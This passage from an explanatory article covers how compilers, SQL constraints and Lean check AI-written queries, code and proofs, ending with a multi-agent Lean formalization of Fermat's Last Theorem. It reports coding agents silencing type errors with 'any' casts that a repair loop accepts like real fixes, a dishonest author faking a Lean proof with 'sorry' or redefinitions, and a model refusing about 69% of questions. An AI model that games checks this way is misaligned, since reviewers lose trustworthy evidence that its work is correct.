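Constraints can also lower accuracy by forcing a model to produce text it would rarely write. When Jivani and colleagues put extra spaces into rigid templates, CodeS-1B's accuracy fell from 91% to 35%, although a Granite model was unaffected. TeCoD avoids this by letting spacing and capitalization vary. A mask can also block a token that extends past the end of a blank in the template. For example, a model may be more likely to generate `1;` as a single token, but a mask that allows only the number rules that token out. Without a correction for this, Llama's accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

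Miyamoto and colleagues also found that their two smaller models returned the right result 5 to 18 points less often under PCC-SQL than with prompting methods. The larger Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B did better under PCC-SQL than with prompting, but it had refused about 69% of the questions on the Spider version when prompted directly, so part of the gain probably came from answering more of them.

The two systems seem to differ in what the constraint contributes. A TeCoD template contains most of a correct query, which the model might not have generated by itself, while a grammar or a policy only removes options, and the model still has to select the right one from those that remain.

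### A valid query that returns 250 instead of 150

Suppose someone asks the shop's database for the total value of the orders that contain books, and a model writes this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
WHERE items.category = 'book'
```

A join pairs each row of one table with every matching row of the other. Order 1 has two items, so its total appears twice in the joined table:

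| orders.id | orders.total | items.id |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 |

The query returns 250, but the two orders are worth 150 together.

The query passes every check. It parses, the names it uses exist, `total` is a number, and it runs without error. A policy that allows totals only inside sums permits it, and a constrained decoder would have allowed every token. The result, 250, does not look like a mistake to someone who doesn't already know the answer.

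A correct query uses the items only to select orders:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE id IN (SELECT order_id FROM items WHERE category = 'book')
```

Using `SUM(DISTINCT orders.total)` in the original query doesn't fix it, because the query would then count two different orders of 100 as one. It returns the correct total of 150 for the two orders here, so testing it on them would not reveal the error.

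A stricter formal rule could catch the error, but it could also flag correct queries. In the schema, `order_id` is a foreign key whose values can repeat, so one order may match several items. A program could flag any query that joins the tables on `order_id` and then sums a column of `orders`. But if `orders` also had a column for a handling fee charged per item, adding up that fee once for every item would be correct, and the rule would still flag it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what each column means, which the schema does not record.

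### How often valid queries are wrong

In Miyamoto and colleagues' results for questions that the policy allowed, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B under PCC-SQL produced a valid query (one that was permitted and ran) for 83% of the Spider questions and 80% of the BIRD questions. Its query returned the reference result for only 48% and 18% of the questions, respectively. Judged by the reference results, 42% of the valid queries on Spider and 77% of those on BIRD were wrong.

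Stronger text-to-SQL systems do better. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) used a leading generator from 2025 in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. Its queries returned the same results as the reference queries for 83% of questions in Spider, 59% in BIRD and 57% in KaggleDBQA, which draws on databases from data-science competitions.

All these figures depend on execution accuracy, which runs the generated query and a human-written reference query on one database and compares the results. These scores can be wrong because the reference query may be faulty. For example, BIRD's reference query for the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia, counts rows instead of distinct cities. The count happens to be right for Orange County, but the same query would return 36 for Loudoun County, which has 36 rows and 16 cities. A generated query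 with the same fault scores as correct, and a correct query scores as wrong if the reference query returns the wrong result on the database used.

Several groups have audited the reference answers. Chen and colleagues reviewed BIRD's whole development set, which researchers use for testing. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, put all 11,840 Spider examples through parsing, schema checks, execution, 13 fixed rules and two language-model judges. Jin and colleagues, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), examined a small version of BIRD and the public answers of Spider 2.0-Snow, part of a newer benchmark modelled on company databases. The error rates for Jin and colleagues' audit are as reported by Sabadosh and Kotsovsky.

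| Audit | What the auditors examined | Items with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All 1,534 items of BIRD's development set | 577 (37.6%) |
| Jin and colleagues | 498 items of BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 121 public answers of Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% |
| Alrashed and colleagues | 90 reference queries that their verifier had rejected | 63 (70%) |
| Sabadosh and Kotsovsky | 367 Spider items that their checks had flagged | 263 (72%) |

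For the last two rows, the auditors looked only at items already under suspicion, so the figures are not error rates for a benchmark. The faults include ambiguous questions and bad data as well as wrong SQL.

Schema checks catch almost none of these errors. All the Spider queries parsed, and 99.97% of them ran. One of the 13 fixed rules did find 17 queries that joined tables without a joining condition, and all 17 were real bugs. The query that returned 250 has a joining condition, and none of the 13 rules covers its mistake.

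The data sometimes violate the schema. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky found 41,927 rows whose foreign keys match no row in the referenced table, which is possible because SQLite does not enforce foreign keys by default. About 2,400 of these rows are in the `flight_2` database, where Chen and colleagues found stray spaces in the text values, probably the same fault. A join on such values leaves rows out without raising an error.

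After Chen and colleagues repaired the faulty items, their own system's accuracy rose from 63% to 90%, and that of a rival system using the same model rose from 57% to 84%. I would treat the 90% with some caution. Judging by the original scores, the auditors found fault with about 537 of the 564 items that Chen and colleagues' system had failed, but with only 40 of the 970 it had passed. Some imbalance is natural, because a faulty reference makes a correct query fail, but the same pattern would appear if the auditors had checked the failures more closely than the passes.

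The faults also affect TeCoD's figures, because its test templates came from BIRD's reference queries. If a reference query was wrong, the template made the model repeat the error, and the benchmark counted the result as correct. The scores near 90% therefore measure how well TeCoD reproduces approved queries, whose correctness has to be checked separately.

It is even less clear how often a model's valid queries are wrong on large, realistic databases. If more than 60% of Spider 2.0-Snow's public answers are faulty, a score on that benchmark can't establish the error rate on a company's own data. Faulty benchmark items also make rankings unreliable. When Jin and colleagues corrected 100 BIRD items and reran 16 systems, some moved by as many as nine places.

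### Checking the query against the question

Catching the query that returned 250 requires a description of what the user meant, which the schema doesn't contain. Alrashed and colleagues compared three ways of getting that description from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The simplest method is to show the model the question and the query and ask whether they match. In *back-translation*, one instance of the model sees only the query and the schema and writes the question that the query seems to answer. Another instance rates how well this matches the user's question on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system rejects anything below 4. The third method has the model invent a tiny database and work out the expected answer to the user's question on it. The system then runs the query on that database and compares the result with the expected answer.

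| Method | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Back-translation | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic database | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |

These rates depend on the benchmarks' reference answers, some of which are faulty. After allowing for this, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that the synthetic database accepts about 41% of wrong queries and rejects about 4% of correct ones. By this estimate, the database is a much better filter than the table suggests, but still far from a sound checker.

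Combining methods helps because their errors are nearly independent. Of the wrong queries, 40% passed both back-translation and the synthetic database, close to the 39% expected if the errors were fully independent. This is more encouraging than the usual result of repeated votes by similar judges, presumably because the model does a different task in each method.

The generator was right on 73% of questions (p = 0.73), and the combined filter accepted 67.4% of the correct queries (b = 0.674) and 36.4% of the wrong ones (a = 0.364). With these values, the formula for accepted outputs gives 83% correct among the accepted queries. The measured figure was 83.1%, with 59% of the questions answered. The filter lowers the average score if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but raises it if a wrong answer loses twice as many. The combined check takes more than 90 seconds per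 query.

Back-translation relies entirely on a model's judgment. It may well miss the double counting, since a natural description of the faulty query is "the total value of orders that contain books", which is what the user asked for. The evidence from Chen and colleagues is also modest. Their system uses back-translation both to check queries and to correct them, and removing that step lowered its accuracy on BIRD by 1.4 points, measured against the unrepaired references.

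Testing a query on the synthetic database is only partly a formal check, because the database engine runs the query by fixed rules but the model supplies both the data and the expected answer. The test would expose the double counting if the model happened to invent an order with two books and added up the orders correctly. If every invented order had one book, the faulty query would pass. The model can also make a correct query appear wrong. In one test, it recorded missing heights as −1, so a correct query for the average height returned the wrong number.

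A company can instead define its terms before anyone asks a question. For example, someone specifies that a "completed sale" is a row with `status = 2`, or writes the formula for the value of an order, and generated queries must use that definition. A program can check by fixed rules that they do. But a person has to get the definition right, and a model still has to infer whether a user who says "sales" means completed sales.

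TeCoD provides some measured evidence for this approach, because each of its templates sets the structure of a whole query in advance. An expert's template for "the total value of orders that contain [category]" would include the nested query, and the model could not change it to the query that returns 250. The system still has to recognise that a question fits a template. TeCoD's matcher found the suitable template for 92% of the BIRD questions that had one.

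## Programs checked by a compiler's type system

A compiler for a typed language checks a program before it runs. It works out a type for every expression and rejects the program if an operation does not fit the types of its values. If `age` is a number, `age + 1` passes, but `age("Ann")` does not, because a number is not a function. The check needs no test inputs, and its result applies to every run of the program.

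A type system has *type soundness* if a program that passes the check never gets *stuck*. A program is stuck when it hasn't finished but the language has no rule for what to do next, as when it tries to call a number as if it were a function. The usual proof has two parts. *Progress* means that a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step. *Preservation* means that each step leaves the program well-typed. Together they imply soundness, because the program is still well-typed after any number of steps and so can continue unless it has finished.

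This guarantee does not cover many kinds of failure. Dividing by zero does not count as getting stuck if the language defines the result, for instance as stopping with an error. A well-typed program can also run forever or return a wrong answer. For example, a function that multiplies two numbers when it should add them has the same type as the correct function.

### TypeScript and Rust

TypeScript adds types to JavaScript. Its designers let some faulty programs through on purpose, because a sound checker would have rejected too much ordinary JavaScript. This program compiles:

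```ts
const names: string[] = ["Ann"];
const mixed: (string | number)[] = names;
mixed.push(7);
names.map(name => name.toUpperCase());
```

Both variables refer to the same list, so the third line puts a number in the list of names. The program then crashes on the last line, when it tries to convert 7 to uppercase.

TypeScript also has several *escape hatches*, constructs that switch off the check for part of a program. The compiler accepts any operation on a value of type `any`. A type assertion such as `data as Order` makes the compiler treat a value as an order even if it is not one, and an exclamation mark after a value makes the compiler treat it as present even if it is missing. The compiler removes the types before the program runs, so nothing checks these assumptions later.

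Rust's much stricter type system aims at memory safety, which means that no part of a program should read memory that another part has freed or changed unexpectedly. At any moment, code may hold either several read-only references to a value or a single reference that can change it. The guarantee applies outside blocks marked `unsafe`. Inside them, the programmer may do things the compiler cannot check, and a mistake can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses.

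The trusted base of nearly every Rust program includes the compiler, rustc, and the `unsafe` blocks in Rust's standard library. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) puts the relevant part of rustc at more than 600,000 lines, compared with the few thousand that check proofs in Lean. Researchers have proved soundness for smaller languages modelled on Rust, but not for everything that rustc accepts.

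### Types for a money transfer

Suppose Ann owes Bob €50, and a payment program in Rust has this function:

```rust
fn transfer(payer: String, payee: String, cents: i64)
```

Suppose a model should write `transfer(ann, bob, 5000)` but swaps the names, giving `transfer(bob, ann, 5000)`. The first two arguments are both strings, so the call compiles, and the program takes €50 from Bob instead of Ann.

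Distinct types for the two roles prevent this:

```rust
struct Payer(String);
struct Payee(String);

fn transfer(payer: Payer, payee: Payee, cents: u64)
```

If `ann` is now a `Payer` and `bob` a `Payee`, the compiler rejects the swapped call. The change from `i64` to `u64` rules out negative amounts, which could have reversed the payment. (In TypeScript, writing `type Payer = string` would achieve nothing, because the compiler treats the new name as another word for `string`. The programmer has to make the two types differ in structure.)

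A model can still attach the wrong label, for example by writing `Payer(bob)` when Bob is not the payer. The programmer can reduce this risk by letting only the login code create a `Payer`. If the login code is correct, every payer is then an account whose owner has logged in.

These types don't show that Ann owed Bob the money. The function could also require an `Invoice` that only the billing code can create, and Rust can make a payment use up the `Invoice`, so code that pays the same value twice doesn't compile. But the compiler establishes only that the value came from the billing code. If that code issues an invoice for goods that never arrived, or creates two values for one invoice, the program still type-checks and makes a payment that nobody owes.

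### Blocking type errors during generation

Constrained decoding can keep a model's code within the grammar of a programming language, as it does for SQL, but this prevents few compile errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that 94% of the compile errors in model-written TypeScript came from failed type checks and only 6% from syntax errors.

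They give the example of a model that has written this much of a function:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Here `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs a string.

| Possible next text | Grammar alone | Grammar and types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocked | Blocked | A bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allowed | Blocked | There is no variable called `number` |
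| `()` | Allowed | Blocked | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allowed | Blocked | The first argument would be a number |
| `.toString()` | Allowed | Allowed | This turns the number into a string |

Without type constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile.

An ordinary type checker can't make these decisions because it checks finished programs, while the decoder has to determine whether an unfinished program can still become a well-typed one. Mündler and colleagues use a *prefix automaton*, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and updates its state. Each state records the position in the grammar, the variables defined so far with their types, and the type that the current expression must have. From every state the automaton can enter, some continuation leads to a complete, well-typed program, so the model is not in a dead end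 as long as the text so far leads to some state.

To preserve this property, the automaton must determine whether the current expression can still reach the required type. It searches a graph in which types are the points and operations are the links between them:

1. It lists the types that the current expression could have as it stands. For `num`, this is only `number`.
2. It follows the operations available on each type. The member `.toString` leads from `number` to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`.
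3. If the search reaches the required type, the automaton allows the text. Otherwise it blocks it.

The search might never end, because functions have members that are themselves functions, and so on. It therefore skips types much more complicated than its starting and target types. This makes the decoder incomplete, since it blocks some unusual but well-typed programs. It is still sound, because the search succeeds only when it finds a path.

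Checking every token in the model's vocabulary this way was so slow that no benchmark task finished within five minutes. The decoder instead draws one token, checks it, and draws again if the check fails. For the smallest model tested, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Generation took 39% longer on one benchmark and 52% longer on the other.

The experiments used six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. When the models wrote functions from a description, 540 of 6,120 programs failed to compile without constraints, compared with 211 with type constraints. Averaged over models, type constraints reduced compile errors by about three quarters on HumanEval and just over half on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have removed less than a tenth of the compile errors on either benchmark.

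The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are plain averages over the six models and two benchmarks, and the last column is the average of each model's relative gain.

| Task | Passed without constraints | Passed with type constraints | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function from a description | 58.8% | 60.6% | 3.5% |
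| Translating a function from Python | 74.0% | 77.2% | 5.0% |
| Repairing code that did not compile | 31.6% | 39.1% | 37.0% |

The relative gain for repair looks large partly because weak models had low scores to begin with. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from 11.6% to 20.9% on HumanEval.

The gain in the writing task was small because only 9% of the programs failed to compile, while more than 40% failed their tests. Almost four fifths of the failing programs had therefore compiled, and a type constraint doesn't change those. Many of the programs that it did make compile were correct, such as 17 of 26 for Gemma 2 27B.

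These results also assume a better decoder than the existing one, which covers only part of TypeScript. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and used the decoder only where compilation failed. The figures therefore leave out any harm the constraints might do to programs that were already correct. Most of the remaining compile errors came from programs that the model never finished writing. For instance, when the decoder stopped CodeLlama from using a nonexistent member, the model wrote an ever longer chain of string operations until it ran out of time.

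### Compiling an unfinished program

Type-constrained decoding needs a model's token scores, as the SQL decoders do. It also needs a new implementation of the language's type rules, which would be an enormous job for Rust. Generative compilation, which Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids both requirements by turning the unfinished program into a complete one that the Rust compiler, rustc, can check.

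In an example adapted from theirs, a model is writing a function that removes an eight-byte header from a message and has got this far:

```rust
fn strip_header(text: &mut String) -> usize {
    let header = &text[..8];
    text.drain(..8);
    let urgent = header.
```

The variable `header` refers to the first eight bytes inside `text`. The next line deletes those bytes, and the last line then uses `header`, which Rust forbids. No continuation can repair this, because the mistake is in code the model has already written. A constrained decoder could only block the dot, which would push the model towards a strange continuation without letting it go back to fix the mistake.

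Generative compilation works as follows:

1. While the model writes, a program called a *sealor* takes the latest version of the text and keeps every finished statement as it is.
2. From the unfinished statement, it keeps only what every continuation would contain. Whatever follows `header.`, the code will use `header`, so the sealor writes `&header;`.
3. It adds a placeholder that fits any type and closes the open brackets.
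4. Rustc checks the result. The system ignores errors that later text could still resolve, such as a call to a function that the model has yet to define.
5. If an error remains, the system stops the model, returns the unfinished code with the error message, and has it start again.
6. When the model finishes, rustc checks the complete program in the ordinary way, with no errors ignored.

For the example, rustc receives this:

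```rust
fn strip_header(text: &mut String) -> usize {
    let header = &text[..8];
    text.drain(..8);
    &header;
    placeholder()
}
```

The compiler rejects the program for misusing `header`, and the model can replace the reference with a copy of the header before writing the rest of the function.

A constrained decoder must be sound at every token because it cannot undo what the model has written. A sealor can miss an error, since a later check will catch it. Completeness matters more for a sealor, because a false alarm would make the model discard a correct prefix. The sealor is also outside the trusted base, because the finished program must still pass ordinary compilation.

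Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used Lean to prove two properties of a sealor for Featherweight Rust, a core language that has Rust's rules for moving and borrowing values but no conditionals, loops or function calls. The sealor is complete for any text, meaning that if some continuation would make the text a well-typed program, the sealed version is well-typed too. This holds because the sealor keeps only requirements that every continuation must meet. The sealor is also sound at the end of each statement, meaning that if the sealed version is well-typed there, a well-typed continuation exists. The soundness proof is short because the sealed program is itself one of the possible continuations.

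The work in Lean also turned up mistakes in the published rules of Featherweight Rust. One rule required a new variable's name to be unused before the variable's initial value was evaluated, but evaluating that value could declare the same name.

For real Rust, the evidence for the sealor is informal arguments for each language feature and 329 tests of the implementation. The theorems also cover only whether the check accepts the text, not whether an error message describes the real mistake.

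### How often code that compiles is wrong

The experiments with generative compilation are among the better recent evidence on this because they report both compile errors and test results for the same outputs. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, translated files of C libraries into Rust and wrote small Rust programs using libraries whose interfaces had changed too recently for the models to have learned them. The models received either no feedback, the compiler's errors after each complete attempt, or errors both during and after generation. The figures are averages over the models, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

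| Task | Compiler feedback | Compiled | Passed tests | Share of compiling programs that failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | None | 38% | 25% | 35% |
| Translation | After generation | 81% | 50% | 39% |
| Translation | During and after | 87% | 52% | 40% |
| Changed libraries | None | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| Changed libraries | After generation | 77% | 69% | 10% |
| Changed libraries | During and after | 86% | 74% | 15% |

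Most of the improvement came from ordinary feedback after generation, which cut the compile error rate across both tasks from 65.9% to 20.7%. Adding feedback during generation cut it further, to 13.1%. The error rate fell in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task and stayed the same in the other, though only nine of the differences were statistically significant. In 11 of the 14, the share of programs that passed their tests was highest with the added feedback. Some of these gains are tiny. Opus's rise from 85.0% to 86.7% on the changed libraries is one program out of 60, since there were 30 tasks with two runs each.

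The strongest models produced very few compile errors but still wrote many incorrect programs. With feedback during and after generation, only 2.6% of Opus's translations failed to compile, but 62.3% passed their tests, so more than a third of the translations that compiled were wrong.

The two tasks probably differ because types cover more of what can go wrong in one than in the other. When an interface is new to a model, the model calls functions with the wrong arguments, which the compiler can detect. A translated library has to behave like the original in every respect, and most of that behaviour is not in the types. The translation figures also come from unusually hard cases. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues started with a benchmark of 100 libraries and kept the 20 that GPT 5.3 and Opus 4.8 had not solved at the first attempt, so the rate on ordinary work should be lower.

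In both tasks, as feedback helped more programs compile, a larger share of the programs that compiled were wrong. The programs that compiled only after repair may have come mostly from hard problems, as with retries on a batch of mixed difficulty. Some repairs may also have fixed the compile error without making the program correct. The averages can't separate the two explanations. Either way, compiling was somewhat weaker evidence of correctness after many rounds of repair than after none.

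### What richer types cost

The argument for richer types is that when a programmer moves a requirement from a comment into a type, the compiler checks it for all runs. The types for payer and payee, for example, made the compiler reject code that swaps the accounts. Each requirement expressed as a type narrows the specification gap and also applies to any code that a model adds later. Lean's types can even state theorems. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) similarly argues that types help AI fit new code into a project without breaking the existing code's assumptions. It reports fast growth in several typed languages, but GitHub sells an AI coding tool, and wider use does not show that programs in these languages are more often correct.

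One drawback is that somebody has to define `Payer` and `Payee` correctly and use them throughout the program. The type-constrained decoder makes the model itself write more type annotations than TypeScript requires, including one for every function parameter and return value, because code without them often failed to compile.

Stricter checkers also reject more correct programs. Rust's compiler normally rejects code that holds mutable references to two elements of a list at once, even if the elements are plainly different, because its rules treat the list as a whole. Some of a model's work then goes into satisfying the compiler. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation on difficult tasks in which 18% to 39% of the Rust programs from three leading models of the time failed to compile, as did 40% to 60% of programs in OCaml and Haskell, two strictly typed languages with less training data.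 Some of those programs would no doubt have run incorrectly, but others may only have broken a rule that the task did not need.

The programmer Armin Ronacher reports that adding a type check to a coding agent's loop made its results worse in his own tests. The agent first got its code running, found the type errors late, and used up much of its limited context fixing them. Checking after every edit used even more context. He also says that models can hardly read the most complicated TypeScript types.

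This conflicts with the results for Rust, where compiler feedback more than doubled the share of programs that passed their tests. The difference may depend partly on when the compiler reports errors and how many it reports at once. Reports after generation contained 13.8 error messages on average, compared with 5.5 for reports during generation. The median report during generation came 3 lines after the mistake, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran at the end. Feedback after generation added 233 seconds per task, while feedback during generation added 135 seconds. But the Rust experiments used a fixed sequence of steps, while Ronacher describes agents that decide when to check, so both findings may be right.

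A model can also bypass type checks with an escape hatch such as TypeScript's `any`. If a program has distinct types for payer and payee, `transfer(bob as any, ann as any, 5000)` still compiles, even if the two people are in the wrong order. A repair loop accepts this as readily as a real fix, because both remove the error.

Coding agents appear to use escapes often. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by AI agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript types. The agents added `any` nine times as often as the people did, with an average of 2.16 additions per pull request against 0.24. They also used more type assertions and more assertions that a value is not missing. The agents varied, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it.

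The ninefold figure probably overstates the difference in habits. It measures uses per pull request rather than per line, and the agents used more of every advanced type feature that Lee and colleagues studied, including the safe ones. The agents' changes may have been longer or more concerned with types. The study did not examine whether the added escapes caused failures.

Projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%, while they accepted only 25.3% of the people's and rejected 2.6%. If the rest were still undecided, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' pull requests that they had decided on, and about 91% of the people's. Lee and colleagues found the agents' higher overall acceptance rate surprising and worry that reviewers let type problems accumulate, but the rejection rates suggest a different reading.

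A project can configure its tools to report escapes from the compiler's checks as errors. A common add-on for TypeScript does this for every explicit `any`, and a single line at the top of a Rust library or program makes the compiler reject `unsafe` blocks in it, though not in the other libraries it uses. Such a rule is more reliable than a prompt instruction, which the Rust experiments used to keep models from using `unsafe`. But it also rejects correct programs that need an escape, such as code that controls hardware directly, so a person has to review and permit those exceptions.

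## Mathematical proofs checked by Lean

The types in the payment program restrict which values `transfer` accepts, but they don't specify what it does with them. Lean is a programming language whose types can also state mathematical propositions. A program of such a type is a proof of the proposition, so Lean checks the proof by checking the program's type.

This works because each kind of proposition corresponds to a kind of data:

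| Proposition | What a proof of it is |
|---|---|
| p and q | A pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q |
| p or q | A proof of one of them, with a label for which one |
| p implies q | A function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q |
| P(n) holds for every n | A function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n) |
| False | Nothing, since this type has no values |

Here is a complete Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

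```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. The theorem takes two propositions and a proof `h` of "p and q", and must return a proof of "q and p". The program comes after `:=`. Since `h` is a pair, `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p, and the angle brackets pair them with the proof of q first. Without the swap, the program would be `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, which has the type `p ∧ q`, and Lean would reject it just as Rust rejects a `Payee` in place of a `Payer`.

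Lean also rejects a recursive proof unless the recursion is certain to end, a rule that most languages lack. In Rust, a function that only calls itself compiles with any return type. If Lean allowed this in proofs, such a function could have the type `False`, and anything follows from a proof of `False`. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, explains that programmers can mark a definition as `unsafe` to escape such rules, but that Lean does not allow these definitions in proofs.

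### From source text to the kernel

What a person or a model types is not what Lean finally checks. The text goes through three stages:

1. The *parser* turns the text into a tree of symbols.
2. The *elaborator* fills in what the author left out. In `swap_and`, it works out that the angle brackets must build a proof of "q and p", and which proposition each part proves.
3. The *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks finished proofs, receives the completed program and the statement.

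For `swap_and`, the kernel receives roughly this:

```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The kernel looks up `And.right`, which turns a proof of "p and q" into a proof of q, and `And.left`, which gives a proof of p. It then looks up `And.intro q p`, which takes a proof of q and then a proof of p, and returns a proof of "q and p". The program's type therefore matches the statement, and the kernel stores the theorem under its name so that later proofs can use it. Checking the match can involve calculation. For instance, the kernel can accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by evaluating both sides and finding the same number.

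People rarely write long proofs in this form. They use *tactics*, commands that build the program piece by piece:

```lean
theorem swap_and' (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The `constructor` tactic splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, q and p, and each `exact` line proves one of them. Other, much more powerful tactics can search for a proof or solve a whole class of arithmetic problems, as can the automatic solvers that APOLLO used to fill gaps.

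Readers do not need to trust tactics or the language models that write them, because Lean's kernel checks the proof term that the tactics produce. But the elaborator also translates the theorem statement, so readers do need to trust it to turn the statement as written into the intended formal one.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that a community of mathematicians maintains. The kernel has checked Mathlib's proofs as well, so using them adds no unproved steps. Mathlib's definitions determine what words such as "prime" or "continuous" mean in a theorem's statement.

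The program that reaches Lean's kernel contains no record of who wrote it, so authorship can't affect the check. The kernel checks each theorem against the ones it has already accepted, so it checks the last step of a huge proof as strictly as the first. A referee who has to follow hundreds of pages can't guarantee that. A longer proof does take more computing time to check, and it has more chances to trigger a fault in the kernel, if there is one.

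### Axioms and `sorry`

An *axiom* in Lean is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is known not to be empty, even if there is no way to compute which one. Together with the other two, it gives the law that every proposition is either true or false.

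Anyone can add further axioms to a file, and there are honest reasons to do so. A mathematician might assume a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet and prove what follows from it. The `sorry` placeholder, with which APOLLO marked its gaps, also works through an axiom, one that supplies a proof of any proposition at all:

```lean
theorem two_is_three : 2 = 3 := by sorry
theorem three_is_two : 3 = 2 := two_is_three.symm
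#print axioms three_is_two
```

Lean gives a warning for the first theorem but not for the second, whose own proof is valid. The third line is a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. Here the list contains `sorryAx`, which shows that `three_is_two` depends on an incomplete proof. For `swap_and`, the same command reports no axioms. Some tactics run compiled code to save time, which adds an axiom to the list because the proof then also relies on Lean's compiler.

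The list of axioms doesn't show whether the definitions are right. If someone defines "prime" so that 9 is prime, every theorem about primes in the file may be true of the wrong numbers, and the list will still show no problem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that a dishonest author could redefine something deep in a project where no referee will look, or use characters that look like the usual ones but are different.

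### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. After two months of checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles took about a year to close, eventually with help from Richard Taylor. The corrected proof appeared in 1995.

The theorem was therefore not in doubt in 2026, but nobody had a complete proof that a computer could check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to write one in Lean since 2024, with funding until 2029. The goal for that period is to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which is less than a full proof.

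A small team at Anthropic began its own attempt on 7 August 2026, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run. The only Lean that people wrote was one line stating the goal. A statement of this kind could look like this:

```lean
theorem fermat (n x y z : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (hx : 0 < x)
    (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Dozens of agents running an internal version of Claude wrote the rest. People occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. In its announcement, Anthropic puts the total at about six billion output tokens.

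Earlier attempts had failed because, according to DAPLab, the agents lost track of the project and duplicated each other's work. Members of DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, helped build Prove2Me, the platform that solved the problem. Prove2Me stores every theorem statement as a node in a graph. An agent can prove a statement by assuming simpler ones, which become new nodes that need their own proofs. Agents can work on different parts at once because each proof can be finished before the statements it assumes are proved.

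The agents followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument, which runs by contradiction:

1. A solution with a prime exponent p would yield an unusual elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation.
2. Mazur's theorem shows that a certain structure attached to this curve can't split into smaller parts.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
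4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's turns this form into another one that would have to be of a very simple kind.
5. There are no forms of that kind, so there was no solution.

The agents made many mistakes. They usually had other agents review a statement before trying to prove it. On the last morning, one reviewer passed a false lemma, which another then refuted by computing an example. About an hour and a half before the end, a reviewer realized that it had approved a different lemma because it had cancelled a factor on the wrong side of an equation. These errors slowed the work but could not have made the final result wrong. A false lemma has no proof that the kernel would accept, so no finished proof could have depended on one.

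At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the platform marked the theorem as proved. This did not yet settle the matter, because Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, against only the statements it depends on. Proofs that are valid one at a time might not add up to a proof of the whole, for instance if two theorems each relied on the other. The agents reported the result to the team as pending an independent recheck, which took several steps:

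- The morning after, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from their source text outside the platform.
- A day later, it built everything as one Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on anything other than the three standard axioms, so it would have exposed any remaining `sorry`.
- A tool called comparator confirmed that the final statement was identical to one in a separate reference file, and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.
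- A separate program called nanoda, which implements the kernel's rules in Rust, also accepted every part.

The checked version has about 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. It contains the 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It is more than five times as long as Mathlib.

Anthropic ran these checks itself but published the files, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. A clean build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 GiB of memory. Outsiders will find it harder to confirm how little the humans contributed, because that rests on Anthropic's account of the run.

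### A proof that nobody can read

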